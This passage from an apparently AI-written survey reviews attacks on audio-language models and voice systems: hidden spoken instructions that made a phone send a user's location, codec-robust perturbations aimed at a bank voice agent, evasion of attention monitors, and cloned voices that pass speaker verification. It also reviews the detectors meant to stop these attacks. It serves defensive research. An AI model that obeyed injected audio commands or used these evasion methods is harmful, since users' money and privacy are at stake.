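Liu and colleagues also tested the attack with 20 volunteers and a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone. The volunteers often noticed the voices but didn't understand the words. In one demonstration, a user asked for the weather and a travel route while a hidden instruction made the phone text its location to the attacker. This is stronger evidence of danger than a sandbox result because a real phone took the action.

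#### Separating the voices with CADV

The same researchers designed a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV). It first separates the mixed audio into two tracks, one for the main speaker and one for any other source. A second network turns each track into a numerical description of the voice, and CADV measures how similar they are. Finally, a speech recogniser transcribes the weaker track. CADV blocks the request only if that track is loud enough, comes from a different voice and contains meaningful words.

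CADV doesn't require users to register their voices beforehand, because it only has to detect that two people are giving instructions. For example, a user might say "move 200 dollars to savings" while a stranger's phone plays "send 500 dollars to Alex" in another language.

CADV cut the attacks' average success rate across the ten methods from 49% to about 14%. It did well against instructions disguised as noise, cutting their success rate from 49% to 6%, but foreign-language instructions still succeeded 29% of the time, down from 72%.

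CADV's false alarm rate depended heavily on the surroundings. The researchers played 200 harmless requests against background noise from each of six places. CADV flagged none at a station and 1% on a bus, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting with several people talking. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm suspicious requests, but acknowledge that this also has a drawback.

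CADV also relies on the attacker sounding different from the user. Its designers expect it to be less reliable against a recording or a good clone of the user's voice, but they did not test either. It would probably also miss AudioHijack, which adds no second speaker for CADV to separate.

### Loudspeakers, filters and codecs

Speech in a foreign language stays intelligible after a little echo or compression, but perturbed audio can be much more fragile because it relies on small details of the waveform. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played perturbed audio from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio.

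Noise prepared without accounting for distortion during playback never worked through the air. Once the researchers accounted for it, the model produced the target phrase "Hey Qwen" in all ten runs. Telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference. However, ten runs that varied the model's random choices provide little evidence about other rooms or phones, and waking an assistant is easier than making it complete a transfer.

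Simple processing often stopped the attack. The researchers measured how often "Hey Qwen" still appeared after they changed the sampling rate, reduced the noise or passed the audio through EnCodec, a neural codec:

| Processing | Success with the original file | Success after playback and recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate changed by 40% or more | 0% | 0% |
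| Partial noise reduction | 100% | 100% |
| Full noise reduction | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at its highest setting | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec at four lower settings | 0% | 0% |

The recorded version was more fragile than the file, probably because the loudspeaker and microphone had already damaged it. But partial noise reduction did not help, even at 75% strength. Sadasivan and colleagues also warned that an attacker who knew about these defences could design noise to survive them.

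*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) then introduced CodecAttack, which is designed to survive compression. Much of the effect of an ordinary perturbation lies in fine detail that codecs discard. CodecAttack instead changes the internal numbers from which a neural codec rebuilds the sound. The resulting changes in the sound are mostly at frequencies that codecs preserve, with about 88% of their energy below 4,000 hertz, compared with 70% for an ordinary perturbation.

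To check that this was the reason for its success, they compared CodecAttack with a perturbation of the waveform that they had also prepared to withstand compression. Both targeted Qwen2-Audio in the role of a bank's voice agent. At 128 kilobits per second, the results were:

| Codec | CodecAttack | Waveform perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, common in internet calls | 88% | 26% |
| MP3 | 88% | 24% |
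| AAC | 2% | 0% |

Neither attack had used MP3 or AAC during preparation. Success with MP3 therefore suggests that CodecAttack doesn't rely on the quirks of one codec, but the near-total failure with AAC shows that the codec still matters. AAC protected a second model, Qwen2.5-Omni, less well, and the attack worked on it 54% to 66% of the time in the banking scenario. Heavy compression with Opus, at 16 kilobits per second, cut the success rate on that model to 36%.

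Compression can stop attackers who haven't planned for it, but a bank shouldn't count on it against those who have. Roh and colleagues present CodecAttack as the only attack that survives compression without altering the victim's model. They list Ziv and colleagues' method as changing the model's internal values, but that method adds noise to the waveform. Roh and colleagues did not test whether that noise survives a codec.

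CodecAttack also has serious limits. The attacker needs the target model's weights, and audio prepared for one of the three models did not work on the other two. The changes to the audio are large, with about a quarter of the recording's power in the comparison above. That is far more than AudioHijack's, although such measures don't reliably predict what people notice. Speech remained intelligible, but intelligible speech can still sound altered.

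The banking test also checked only whether the model's reply contained the attacker's text, such as a confirmation of a transfer. That reply wouldn't move any money unless the bank's software acted on it. The attacker in this scenario phones the bank, but the researchers did not report results for traditional telephone codecs. These codecs could weaken the attack, because 42% of its energy was below 400 hertz and telephone lines remove most sound below 300 hertz.

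Neither study shows perturbed audio that survives both a loudspeaker and a codec. Sadasivan and colleagues' noise worked when played across a room but failed after EnCodec compression, while Roh and colleagues kept the whole path digital. Audio uploaded as a file has to survive only the codec, so uploading looks like the more practical route for an attacker for now.

### How detectors look for perturbed audio

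The easiest defence is to warn the model. Chen and colleagues added examples of injected instructions to the prompt and told the model to ignore such instructions. For most kinds of misbehaviour, this lowered AudioHijack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points. They also asked the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request. It wrongly flagged only 4% of legitimate replies but missed 72% of attacks. It hardly ever flagged replies that falsely claimed the recording was empty, which look like ordinary answers.

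Other detectors examine the audio or the model's reaction to it.

#### Disagreement between recognisers

Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program independently, so that a fault in one version makes its output differ from the others. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to speech recognition in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*. Their detector, MVP-EARS, sends each recording to several recognisers and compares the transcripts.

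In one example, a person said "I wish you wouldn't". The recogniser under attack transcribed this as "A sight for sore eyes", but the Google and Amazon recognisers both transcribed it correctly. MVP-EARS converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that words that sound alike count as similar. It then scores how similar each pair of transcripts is, and a classifier uses the scores to decide whether the recording is an attack.

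With three extra recognisers, MVP-EARS was 99.88% accurate on 2,400 legitimate recordings and 2,400 attacks. Its false alarm rate was 0.04% and its miss rate 0.21%. The attacks were made using two methods. When trained on attacks from only one method, versions of the detector with at least two extra recognisers caught at least 99.17% of attacks from the other.

These results depend on attackers being unable to fool several recognisers at once. Zeng and colleagues couldn't produce audio that did this, so they simulated it by changing the similarity scores. A detector trained on simulated attacks that fooled one set of recognisers caught as few as 10% of those that fooled another set. Training on a wider mixture reduced the miss rate to about 2% but raised the false alarm rate to 3.5%. Since the audio didn't exist, it's hard to know how realistic these figures are.

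A more immediate problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that MVP-EARS would probably miss a malicious command that resembles the original sentence. If an attacker changed "200 dollars" to "2,000 dollars" in a transfer request, the transcripts would be nearly identical. A bank could reduce this risk by comparing amounts and account names exactly, instead of relying on overall similarity.

The extra recognisers also have to be accurate. With Kaldi, a less accurate one, overall accuracy fell below 80%. The legitimate recordings in the main test were clear speech read aloud, which recognisers tend to agree on. Strong accents or noisy lines could make them disagree about legitimate calls, and Zeng and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

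MVP-EARS doesn't carry over directly to audio-language models, because several recognisers might all transcribe an altered meeting correctly while the model follows the hidden instruction. A developer could also have the model transcribe the meeting, and a large difference between its transcript and the others might reveal the attack, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

#### Sensitivity to small changes

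Slightly changing a recording usually leaves a person's words recognizable but may disrupt an adversarial perturbation, which can depend on the exact waveform. A detector can therefore change the audio and check whether the model's output changes too. Zeng and colleagues describe an early version that cuts a recording in two, transcribes the halves separately and compares the result with a transcript of the whole. Its designers admitted that an attacker could defeat it by confining the hidden command to one half.

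Another detector, WaveGuard, compares transcripts of audio before and after distortions such as filtering and resampling. Chen and colleagues adapted it to audio-language models by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to possible words. Against AudioHijack, its AUC was below 0.6 (guessing gives 0.5) for all four distortions. The adaptation may partly explain this result, so it doesn't show how well WaveGuard protects the speech recognisers it was designed for.

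Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.85, but the equal error rate was still 21% to 36%. At those rates, a meeting assistant would flag at least a fifth of legitimate recordings and miss the same share of attacks.

This appears to conflict with the findings of Sadasivan and colleagues, whose noise stopped working after a small change in sampling rate, but the two teams used different kinds of perturbation. AudioHijack's echo-like changes may survive distortions that remove ordinary noise, which is the explanation Chen and colleagues favour.

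#### Trained classifiers

A classifier can also learn from examples to recognise perturbed audio. Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, trained a neural network on two kinds of attack. One was Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. The other, a black-box attack, targeted a system that recognises single words and used only that system's inputs and outputs.

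| Training attacks | Test attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 99.3% |
| Black-box | Black-box | 98.4% |
| White-box | Black-box | 82.1% |
| Black-box | White-box | 48.8% |
| Both | White-box | 95.5% |
| Both | Black-box | 96.4% |

Half of the test recordings were legitimate, so 48.8% accuracy is no better than guessing. The classifier was over 99% accurate on new target sentences as long as the attack method stayed the same. It seems to have learned the marks that a particular method leaves.

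But the two sets differed in more than the attack method. One consisted of sentences and the other of single words, and they came from different collections of recordings, so some of the drop may be due to differences in the speech itself. To separate the two causes, Samizade and colleagues would have had to run both attacks on the same recordings. Either way, high accuracy on familiar attacks is poor evidence that a classifier will detect unfamiliar ones.

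#### Monitoring the model's attention

AudioHijack works by drawing the model's attention away from the user's request, and this shift can be measured inside the model. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention each reply gave to the recording and to the request across the model's layers, then trained a simple classifier on the difference.

The detector caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of attacks and legitimate recordings, the false alarm rate was about 2%. At that rate, a service where one recording in a thousand carried an attack would have about 20 false alarms for every attack caught.

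The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the monitor and made the audio draw less attention. The monitor then caught only 69% of attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The attacker's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points, so the change seems worthwhile for the attacker. The test was useful because a detector's first result is often a poor guide to how well it will work once attackers adapt.

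This monitor requires access to the model's internal values, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary API would usually have to rely on the provider to run the monitor.

#### Missing tests

The tests on unfamiliar attacks and informed attackers are uneven:

| Detector | Attack methods absent from training | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| MVP-EARS | At least 99.17% caught | Simulated scores only |
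| Adapted WaveGuard and token masking | AudioHijack only; weak results | No test reported |
| Samizade and colleagues' classifier | Accuracy of 82.1% and 48.8% | No test reported |
| Attention monitor | No test reported | Share caught fell from 93% to 69% |
| CADV | Ten kinds of injection, with none held back as unseen | No test reported |

None of these studies compares a detector's errors across accents or measures them after a codec has compressed the audio. Samizade and colleagues kept their training and test recordings separate but did not examine particular groups of speakers. CADV's tests in six kinds of background noise come closest to everyday conditions, and they revealed its worst weakness.

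The lack of codec tests is a particular problem because compression can weaken an attack without stopping it, and can also make a detector misclassify legitimate speech as tampered with. CodecAttack's recordings would make a demanding test, since they keep working after compression that removes most ordinary perturbations. Roh and colleagues left evaluating defences designed for their attack to future work.

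## Cloned voices and how deepfake detectors recognise them

An attacker who clones a voice doesn't have to hide anything in the sound, because the deception lies in who seems to be speaking.

The best-known frauds have targeted employees. In 2019 the chief executive of a British company transferred more than $200,000 to a supplier in Hungary because a cloned voice on the phone sounded like his manager's (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023, *Warning*). Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, cite a larger case, reported by CNN in 2024. A finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake "chief financial officer", though the voice was only part of that deception. In both cases the victim already had the power to make payments, as does a bank's voice agent with a payment tool.

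### How a short sample becomes a voice

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) explains that most commercial text-to-speech systems work in stages. The front end works out how to say the text, for example turning "£1.99" into "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts what the speech should sound like, and a waveform generator turns that prediction into audio. Older systems offered a few fixed voices, each based on studio recordings of a professional actor.

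Cloning needs far less speech from the target because the model has already learned how speech works in general from many other people, so the sample only has to show how the target's voice differs. In zero-shot cloning, the user supplies the sample and the text to be spoken, and the model imitates the voice without further training. Many systems first condense the sample into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Fine-tuning instead continues the model's training on recordings of the target. Voice conversion starts from someone else's speech and keeps the words while changing the voice.

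*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of real and cloned speech for testing detectors. Its contributors cloned voices from about 10 seconds, 30 seconds or 20 minutes of speech. The 10-second sample represents an attacker who secretly records the victim talking to a voice-verification system, while the longer ones represent material from the internet. The organisers expected the 10-second sample to make the strongest attack despite being the shortest, because it would share the acoustics of the victim's registered recording.

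### Why a clone can pass speaker verification

Speaker verification also uses embeddings. When a customer registers, the system stores an embedding of their voice. On a later call it computes a new one and compares the two, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a drawn as an arrow. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the customer's stored embedding was (3, 4). A call with the embedding (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while a stranger's call with the embedding (4, −3) would score 0. The system accepts any call that scores above a threshold.

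Developers train the embedding network to place recordings of the same person close together and recordings of different people far apart. If all the training speech is human, the network has no examples from which to learn how a person's voice differs from a machine's imitation of it. The clone's designer also tries to reproduce the characteristics that the network measures.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often cloned voices fool a speaker verifier called ECAPA-TDNN. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three openly available speech generators, and set the verifier's threshold to wrongly accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors.

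| Speech generator | Type | Clones accepted | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Raising the threshold enough to stop most Bert-VITS2 clones would also turn away many real customers. Two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, and the average clone scores well inside that range.

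The researchers trained the verifier themselves on a public collection of speech, although the paper presents this as a failure of commercial verification. A bank's own system may do better or worse. The researchers also trained each clone on 20 minutes of the target's speech. That much speech is easy to find if the target is a podcaster, but not for most bank customers. The acceptance rates don't measure what an attacker could do with a few seconds of speech.

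#### Two separate questions

Speaker verification asks whether a voice matches the claimed person. A bank also needs to know whether a live human is speaking, and a deepfake detector answers only part of that question, by estimating whether a speech generator produced the sound. Ideally, the two systems would give these answers:

| Caller | Speaker verification | Deepfake detector |
|---|---|---|
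| The account holder | Match | Real |
| Another person using their own voice | No match | Real |
| A criminal using a good clone | Match | Synthetic |
| An account holder who speaks through a clone of their own voice | Match | Synthetic |

The last row describes real customers. King notes that the term "voice cloning" probably comes from work to give synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease. A bank that blocked all synthetic speech would lock these customers out. A replayed recording of the account holder causes the opposite problem, because the voice matches and the speech is real, but the account holder isn't speaking live.

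### Inside a deepfake detector

A typical modern detector has two main parts, a pretrained speech model and a classifier. For a four-second clip at 16,000 samples per second, the speech model converts 64,000 numbers into about 200 lists of features, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. The classifier combines the lists into a single score, which the operator compares with a threshold.

Common choices for the speech model include wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and XLS-R, all trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. Wav2vec 2.0, for example, learns by picking out which sound belongs in a gap in a recording. XLS-R applies the same approach to 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. The resulting features describe normal speech in fine detail, which probably helps a classifier notice small departures from it.

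AASIST, a widely used classifier, treats moments in time and bands of frequency as points in a network and learns which connections between them help to separate real from synthetic speech. For instance, an odd sound in one frequency band might matter more if it recurs at the end of every word. The original AASIST processes the raw waveform with its own encoder, but developers often replace that encoder with a pretrained speech model, then train the speech model and classifier together on recordings labelled real or synthetic.

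#### Which traces detectors use

No one programs a detector to look for particular faults, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it has learned. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, compared three detectors that share the WavLM speech model but have different classifiers: AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS. They used a method called integrated gradients. If h is the list of features for a recording, h′ is the average for real speech and F is the detector's score, the contribution of feature i is

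(hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(h′ + α(h − h′))/∂hᵢ dα

The method moves gradually from average real speech (α = 0) to the recording (α = 1) and adds up how much each feature changes the score along the way. Summing these contributions within each 20-millisecond frame shows which moments made the recording seem synthetic.

Three researchers then listened to those moments in 100 recordings. AASIST often reacted to unusually clean silence, or to background noise that stopped abruptly. CA-MHFA reacted mainly to short faults in speech sounds, especially "s" and similar consonants. SLS responded to word endings without natural echo and to missing frequency bands. All three detectors tended to treat a natural breath as a sign of real speech, so a generator that imitates breathing well can mislead them.

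To check these observations, the researchers replaced most of the information in silent frames with the average for silence in real speech:

| Classifier | EER before | EER after | Deepfakes passed before | Deepfakes passed after, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 4.06% | 5.08% | 4.06% | 99.99% |
| CA-MHFA | 5.26% | 5.32% | 5.26% | 5.50% |
| SLS | 3.98% | 4.54% | 3.98% | 47.01% |

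AASIST's EER barely changed, but its scores had shifted so far towards "real" that the old threshold let nearly every deepfake through.

The evidence on speech sounds is less consistent. Smoothing over the loudest ones raised AASIST's EER to 17.81% but barely affected CA-MHFA, the detector that seemed to depend on them. At the original threshold, AASIST's miss rate rose to 22.41% and its false alarm rate only to 8.73%, which doesn't fit well with Staněk and colleagues' suggestion that it mistook the smoothing for a sign of synthesis.

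Combining the detectors lowered the EER only slightly, from 3.98% for SLS alone to 3.77%, even though they rely on different traces. The researchers attribute the small gain to shared weaknesses, above all a tendency to flag real speech as fake after heavy compression.

#### Training with noise and codecs

A detector trained only on clean recordings may depend on details that disappear on a noisy street or a phone line. Developers therefore make altered copies of the training recordings, with added noise, echo or codec compression, and keep the original labels. They have to alter both the real and the synthetic recordings, because if they added noise only to the deepfakes, the detector could learn to treat noise as a sign of a fake.

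Hong and colleagues measured how much adding noisy copies of the audio to the training data helped a detector that combined XLS-R with AASIST. On speech with noise at a tenth of its power, the detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 16.24% when trained on clean audio alone. Adding the noisy copies cut this to 2.55% and also lowered the EER on clean audio from 0.83% to 0.53%.

### ASVspoof 5

The ASVspoof challenges are public contests that began in 2015. Their earlier datasets used about 100 speakers recorded in studio conditions. They also contained shortcuts, such as different lengths of silence in real and synthetic clips, that let a detector score well without learning anything about synthesis.

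For the fifth contest, the organisers took real speech from audiobooks that volunteers had read at home on their own equipment. They evened out differences in loudness, duration and silence between the real and synthetic clips. The collection has nearly 2,000 speakers and 32 attacks, and no speaker or attack appears in more than one of its three parts:

| Part | Speakers | Real clips | Synthetic clips | Attacks |
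|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

The contributors who built the development and evaluation attacks could test their clones against stand-in detectors and speaker verifiers, and adjust their generators to fool them. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks also use adversarial filters, which alter synthetic speech to fool a detector, a verifier or both. The organisers passed many of the evaluation clips through codecs or a simulated phone connection.

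None of the 16 attacks appeared in the training data, but about half are variants of generators in the development set, which teams could use to check their systems. One, for example, is a generator from that set with a new waveform generator attached.

Teams could enter a closed condition, which restricted them to the official training data, or an open one, which allowed other data and pretrained speech models. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, report these results, among others:

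| System | Condition | EER |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST baseline, working from the raw waveform | Closed | 29.12% |
| Best closed entry | Closed | 8.61% |
| Fifth-ranked open entry, wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | Open | 4.04% |
| Best open entry, six systems using wav2vec 2.0 | Open | 2.59% |

The fifth-ranked open entry also used AASIST, so the baseline's 29.12% does not show that AASIST is a poor classifier. Most of the improvement over the baseline probably came from pretrained features, wider training data and averaging several systems. All five top open entries trained with added noise, and four also trained with codecs.

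In the closed condition, the hardest attack for entries to detect was MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech. In the open condition, it was among the easiest, and the hardest was YourTTS, a zero-shot cloning system.

A separate track tested speaker verification and deepfake detection together. The organisers' verifier had an EER of about 5% when it only had to tell customers from other people, but much higher error rates against synthetic voices. All the top entries combined a verifier with a detector. Among those that supplied separate scores for the two, the best could keep its rates of rejecting the right person, accepting a different person and accepting a synthetic voice to 4.32% each.

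#### The winner's threshold

The organisers ranked the stand-alone detectors by a cost that weighs the two kinds of error. In the terms used here, it is

cost = 1.90 × false alarm rate + miss rate

The 1.90 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that passing a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a real recording. The organisers ranked systems by their results at the threshold that suited each one best, but they also calculated results at a threshold fixed in advance.

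At that fixed threshold, the winning system would have accepted every deepfake. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores for real speech, but the threshold was about −0.64 because the organisers had assumed a different scale. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) later showed that converting each score y to log(y/(1 − y)) fixes most of the problem. The rules encouraged scores on the expected scale but didn't require them, so the failure is weak evidence against the winning design. Still, a bank that installed the system with the wrong threshold would have had no protection against deepfakes.

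#### Newer results

Commercial detectors have since reached EERs well below 2.59%. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report an EER of 0.14% for their company's detector on the full evaluation set. They also cite a leaderboard run by academics that lists four other commercial systems with EERs between 0.38% and 0.79%. These products didn't have to follow the contest's rules on training data, so their results are only roughly comparable with those of the 2024 entries. Still, error rates this low leave little room to distinguish the best detectors on ASVspoof 5.

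### When the generators change

Hong and colleagues found that a detector's error rate can rise sharply when an attacker switches generators. They trained an XLS-R and AASIST detector on speech from the three generators used against the verifier. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.83% on new speakers cloned with those generators, but 24.84% on speech from eight generators absent from its training. At the higher rate, a bank would flag about a quarter of its honest callers and miss about a quarter of the clones.

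The second test was small, with 157 real clips and 169 synthetic ones. From sampling error alone, the true EER could be anywhere from about 18% to 32%, and roughly 21 clips per generator were too few to show which of the eight was hardest to detect. Many of the clips also came from closed or demonstration-only systems, whose makers have a reason to publish their best samples. Even so, an EER of 18%, the low end of the range, would be more than 20 times the original figure.

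Changing the language affected the detector much less. It was trained on Mandarin, but its EERs on two English collections from ASVspoof 2021 were only 3.48% and 4.59%. Hong and colleagues think the detector had mostly memorised patterns specific to its three training generators.

### Why most flagged calls can be genuine

Every detector flags some real speech, as King points out, and almost all speech in a bank's call centre is real. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are fake, and its detector wrongly flags 3% of real calls and misses 3% of fake ones, error rates close to the best contest result.

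| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Genuine calls | 2,997 | 96,903 | 99,900 |
| Total | 3,094 | 96,906 | 100,000 |

The detector catches 97 of the 100 fakes, but only about 3% of the flagged calls are fake. In general, if p is the share of calls that are fake, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flagged calls that are fake is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

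When fakes are rare, the false alarm rate f matters far more than the miss rate m. Eliminating the misses would catch three more fakes but leave all 2,997 false alarms. Cutting f to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of the flagged calls would be fake.

A flag still raises the chance that a call is fake from 0.1% to about 3%. That could justify asking an extra security question, but hardly blocking the customer's account. Spending five minutes on each of the 3,094 flagged calls would take employees about 258 hours.

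By the same arithmetic, if one call in a thousand is fake instead of one in twenty, and passing a fake is still penalised ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the weight on false alarms in the contest's scoring formula rises from 1.90 to about 100. A detector that ranks first under the contest's assumptions may therefore not be the best choice for a bank.

Newer detectors are considerably more accurate. On ASVspoof 5, Neural Defend's system had a false alarm rate of 0.16% and missed 0.06% of the fakes. At those rates, the bank would get about 160 false alarms and catch nearly all 100 fakes, so just under 40% of its flagged calls would be fake. This assumes the detector does as well on the bank's calls as it did on the audiobook recordings in ASVspoof 5.

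### How well people recognise cloned voices

A bank might pass doubtful calls to an employee, but people make many more mistakes than good detectors make on familiar material. Mai and colleagues asked 529 people to judge whether clips in English or Mandarin were real or fake. Those who heard one clip at a time recognised 73% of the deepfakes and 68% of the real clips. Hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped only slightly. People who heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence picked out the fake 86% of the time, but a bank employee would rarely have a real version for comparison.

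The largest study so far is the one by Müller and Choong, who collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people through an online game. It covered 138 speech generators and compared the results with a similar study from 2021:

| Accuracy | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People, synthetic speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| People, real speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Automatic detector, all speech | 95.5% | 94.5% |

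The steady figure for synthetic speech is an average across generators that differ widely. People recognised 75.4% of the fakes from one older family of systems but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. The detector was less accurate on generators that build speech from codec tokens, much as a language model builds text, and classified 83.7% of those clips correctly. People's accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, but stopped improving at around 20 rounds.

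Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. That may be true, but the real clips also changed between the two studies. The 2021 study used ASVspoof 2019, whose speakers were recorded in a sound-treated room, while the 2026 game included home-made audiobooks and recordings found online. People may instead have mistaken poor recordings for fakes. The game also played clips from hard-to-detect generators more often, which would lower the score for synthetic speech.

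If the bank's employees were as accurate as these players, they would suspect about 36,000 of the 99,900 genuine callers and miss 29 of the 100 fakes. In practice they would probably suspect far fewer callers and miss more fakes, because the players knew that many of the clips were synthetic. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites evidence that knowing this affects how well people do. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that most listening studies also use short clips without context. A fraudster on the phone can add a plausible story and a reason to hurry.

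## Detection of speech from unseen generators

A bank can't choose which speech generator a fraudster uses, and new ones keep appearing. Hong and colleagues found that their detector's equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 24.84% when the generators changed, but their test was small. Some larger studies found that well-known detectors performed close to chance on recent generators, while others report error rates around 1%.

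### How an unfamiliar generator misleads a detector

Training adjusts a detector until its scores separate the real and synthetic recordings in its training data. The detector can rely on any consistent difference between them, even one that has little to do with speech. If every generator in the training data leaves the pauses between words unnaturally silent, the detector can get good results by treating silent pauses as a sign of synthesis.

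A newer generator might fill its pauses with breaths and faint room noise. Its clips then lack the silent pauses that the detector relies on to identify fakes, so they get scores similar to those of real speech, and the EER rises towards 50%. If the real speech in the new test was recorded in a quiet studio, its pauses may be even quieter than the generator's. In that case the detector ranks the fakes as more real than the real speech, and the EER goes above 50%. Reversing every verdict would turn an EER of 70% into one of 30%, but the bank would have to know in advance that the verdicts needed reversing.

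### Harder or merely different

New deepfakes might be harder to detect because they contain fewer faults, or because their faults differ from those the detector has learned. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024) separated these two explanations in *Harder or Different?* by retraining detectors on the new deepfakes.

Let E(A→B) be the EER of a detector trained on collection A and tested on collection B. If D is the old collection and D′ the new one, then

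E(D→D′) − E(D→D) = [E(D′→D′) − E(D→D)] + [E(D→D′) − E(D′→D′)]

The left side is the total rise in the EER. The first bracket is the "hardness gap", the part that remains when the detector has trained on the new collection. The second is the "difference gap", the part that retraining removes. Suppose a detector has an EER of 2% on old fakes and 30% on new ones, and a copy trained on the new fakes has an EER of 5% on them. Of the rise of 28 percentage points, 3 are the hardness gap and 25 are the difference gap.

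The researchers did this with four detectors, using ASVspoof 2019 as the old collection. They first cut the silence from the start and end of every clip, so that the detectors couldn't use its length as a shortcut. The ranges below cover the four detectors, in percentage points:

| New test material | Rise in EER | Hardness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old clips, cut to a quarter of a second | 17.7 to 33.4 | 8.4 to 30.4 | 3.0 to 16.6 |
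| Familiar generators, sent over phone and internet lines | 10.7 to 20.5 | −0.6 to 7.2 | 9.9 to 15.9 |
| Other generators, from voice conversion contests | 14.2 to 26.6 | −2.2 to 1.7 | 14.0 to 25.0 |
| In-the-Wild, online clips of 58 public figures | 30.3 to 78.2 | −6.4 to 0.1 | 30.2 to 79.7 |

Shortening the clips made the task harder for every detector. With unfamiliar generators, nearly all of the rise in error came from the speech differing from the training data rather than being inherently harder to detect. In-the-Wild was no harder than ASVspoof 2019 for detectors trained on In-the-Wild, but one detector without that training must have had an EER of around 78% or more, far worse than chance.

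Müller and colleagues conclude that larger detectors alone won't solve the problem. But they trained on 80% of each collection and tested on the other 20%, so the retrained detectors could exploit any quirk that ran through the whole collection. In-the-Wild might look easy after retraining because its real and fake clips came from different kinds of source. The fakes also date from 2022 or earlier, and newer generators could be harder in the strict sense.

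### Older detectors on newer generators

*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight publicly available detectors, without retraining them, on ten newer generators. Seven were text-to-speech systems released or updated in 2025, and three were voice conversion systems. The collection has 53,628 clips in English and Spanish, of which 3,028 are real speech, 4,600 are unaltered synthetic speech and 46,000 were made by processing the synthetic clips in ten ways.

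| Detector | Training data | Overall EER |
|---|---|---|
| AST-ASVspoof5 | ASVspoof 5 | 28.98% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 39.16% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | VoxCeleb | 43.22% |
| Wav2Vec2-Large | Mixed deepfakes | 44.38% |
| RawNet2 | ASVspoof 2021 | 47.03% |
| Wav2Vec2-ASVspoof5 | ASVspoof 5 | 51.53% |
| Wav2Vec2-DF | Mixed deepfakes | 55.51% |
| AASIST2 | ASVspoof 2019 | 57.86% |

Even the best detector had an EER of almost 29%. AASIST2 did worse than chance, which Sharma and Wang attribute to traces that were missing from the new material or misleading in it. The two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 came first and sixth, so newer training data doesn't guarantee a good result.

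Seed-VC, a voice conversion system, was the hardest generator to detect, and no detector had an EER below 41% on it. Other results depended heavily on the pairing of detector and generator. For example, the researchers used ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker verifier, to measure how far each clip was from typical real speech. Its EER was 10.2% on one text-to-speech system and 62.7% on the voice conversion system OpenVoice v2.

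#### The effect of processing

The next table gives the EER, in per cent, after each kind of processing, with the detectors in the same order as before. "W2V" stands for Wav2Vec2.

| Processing | AST | W2V-AASIST | ECAPA | W2V-Large | RawNet2 | W2V-ASVspoof5 | W2V-DF | AASIST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 54.4 |
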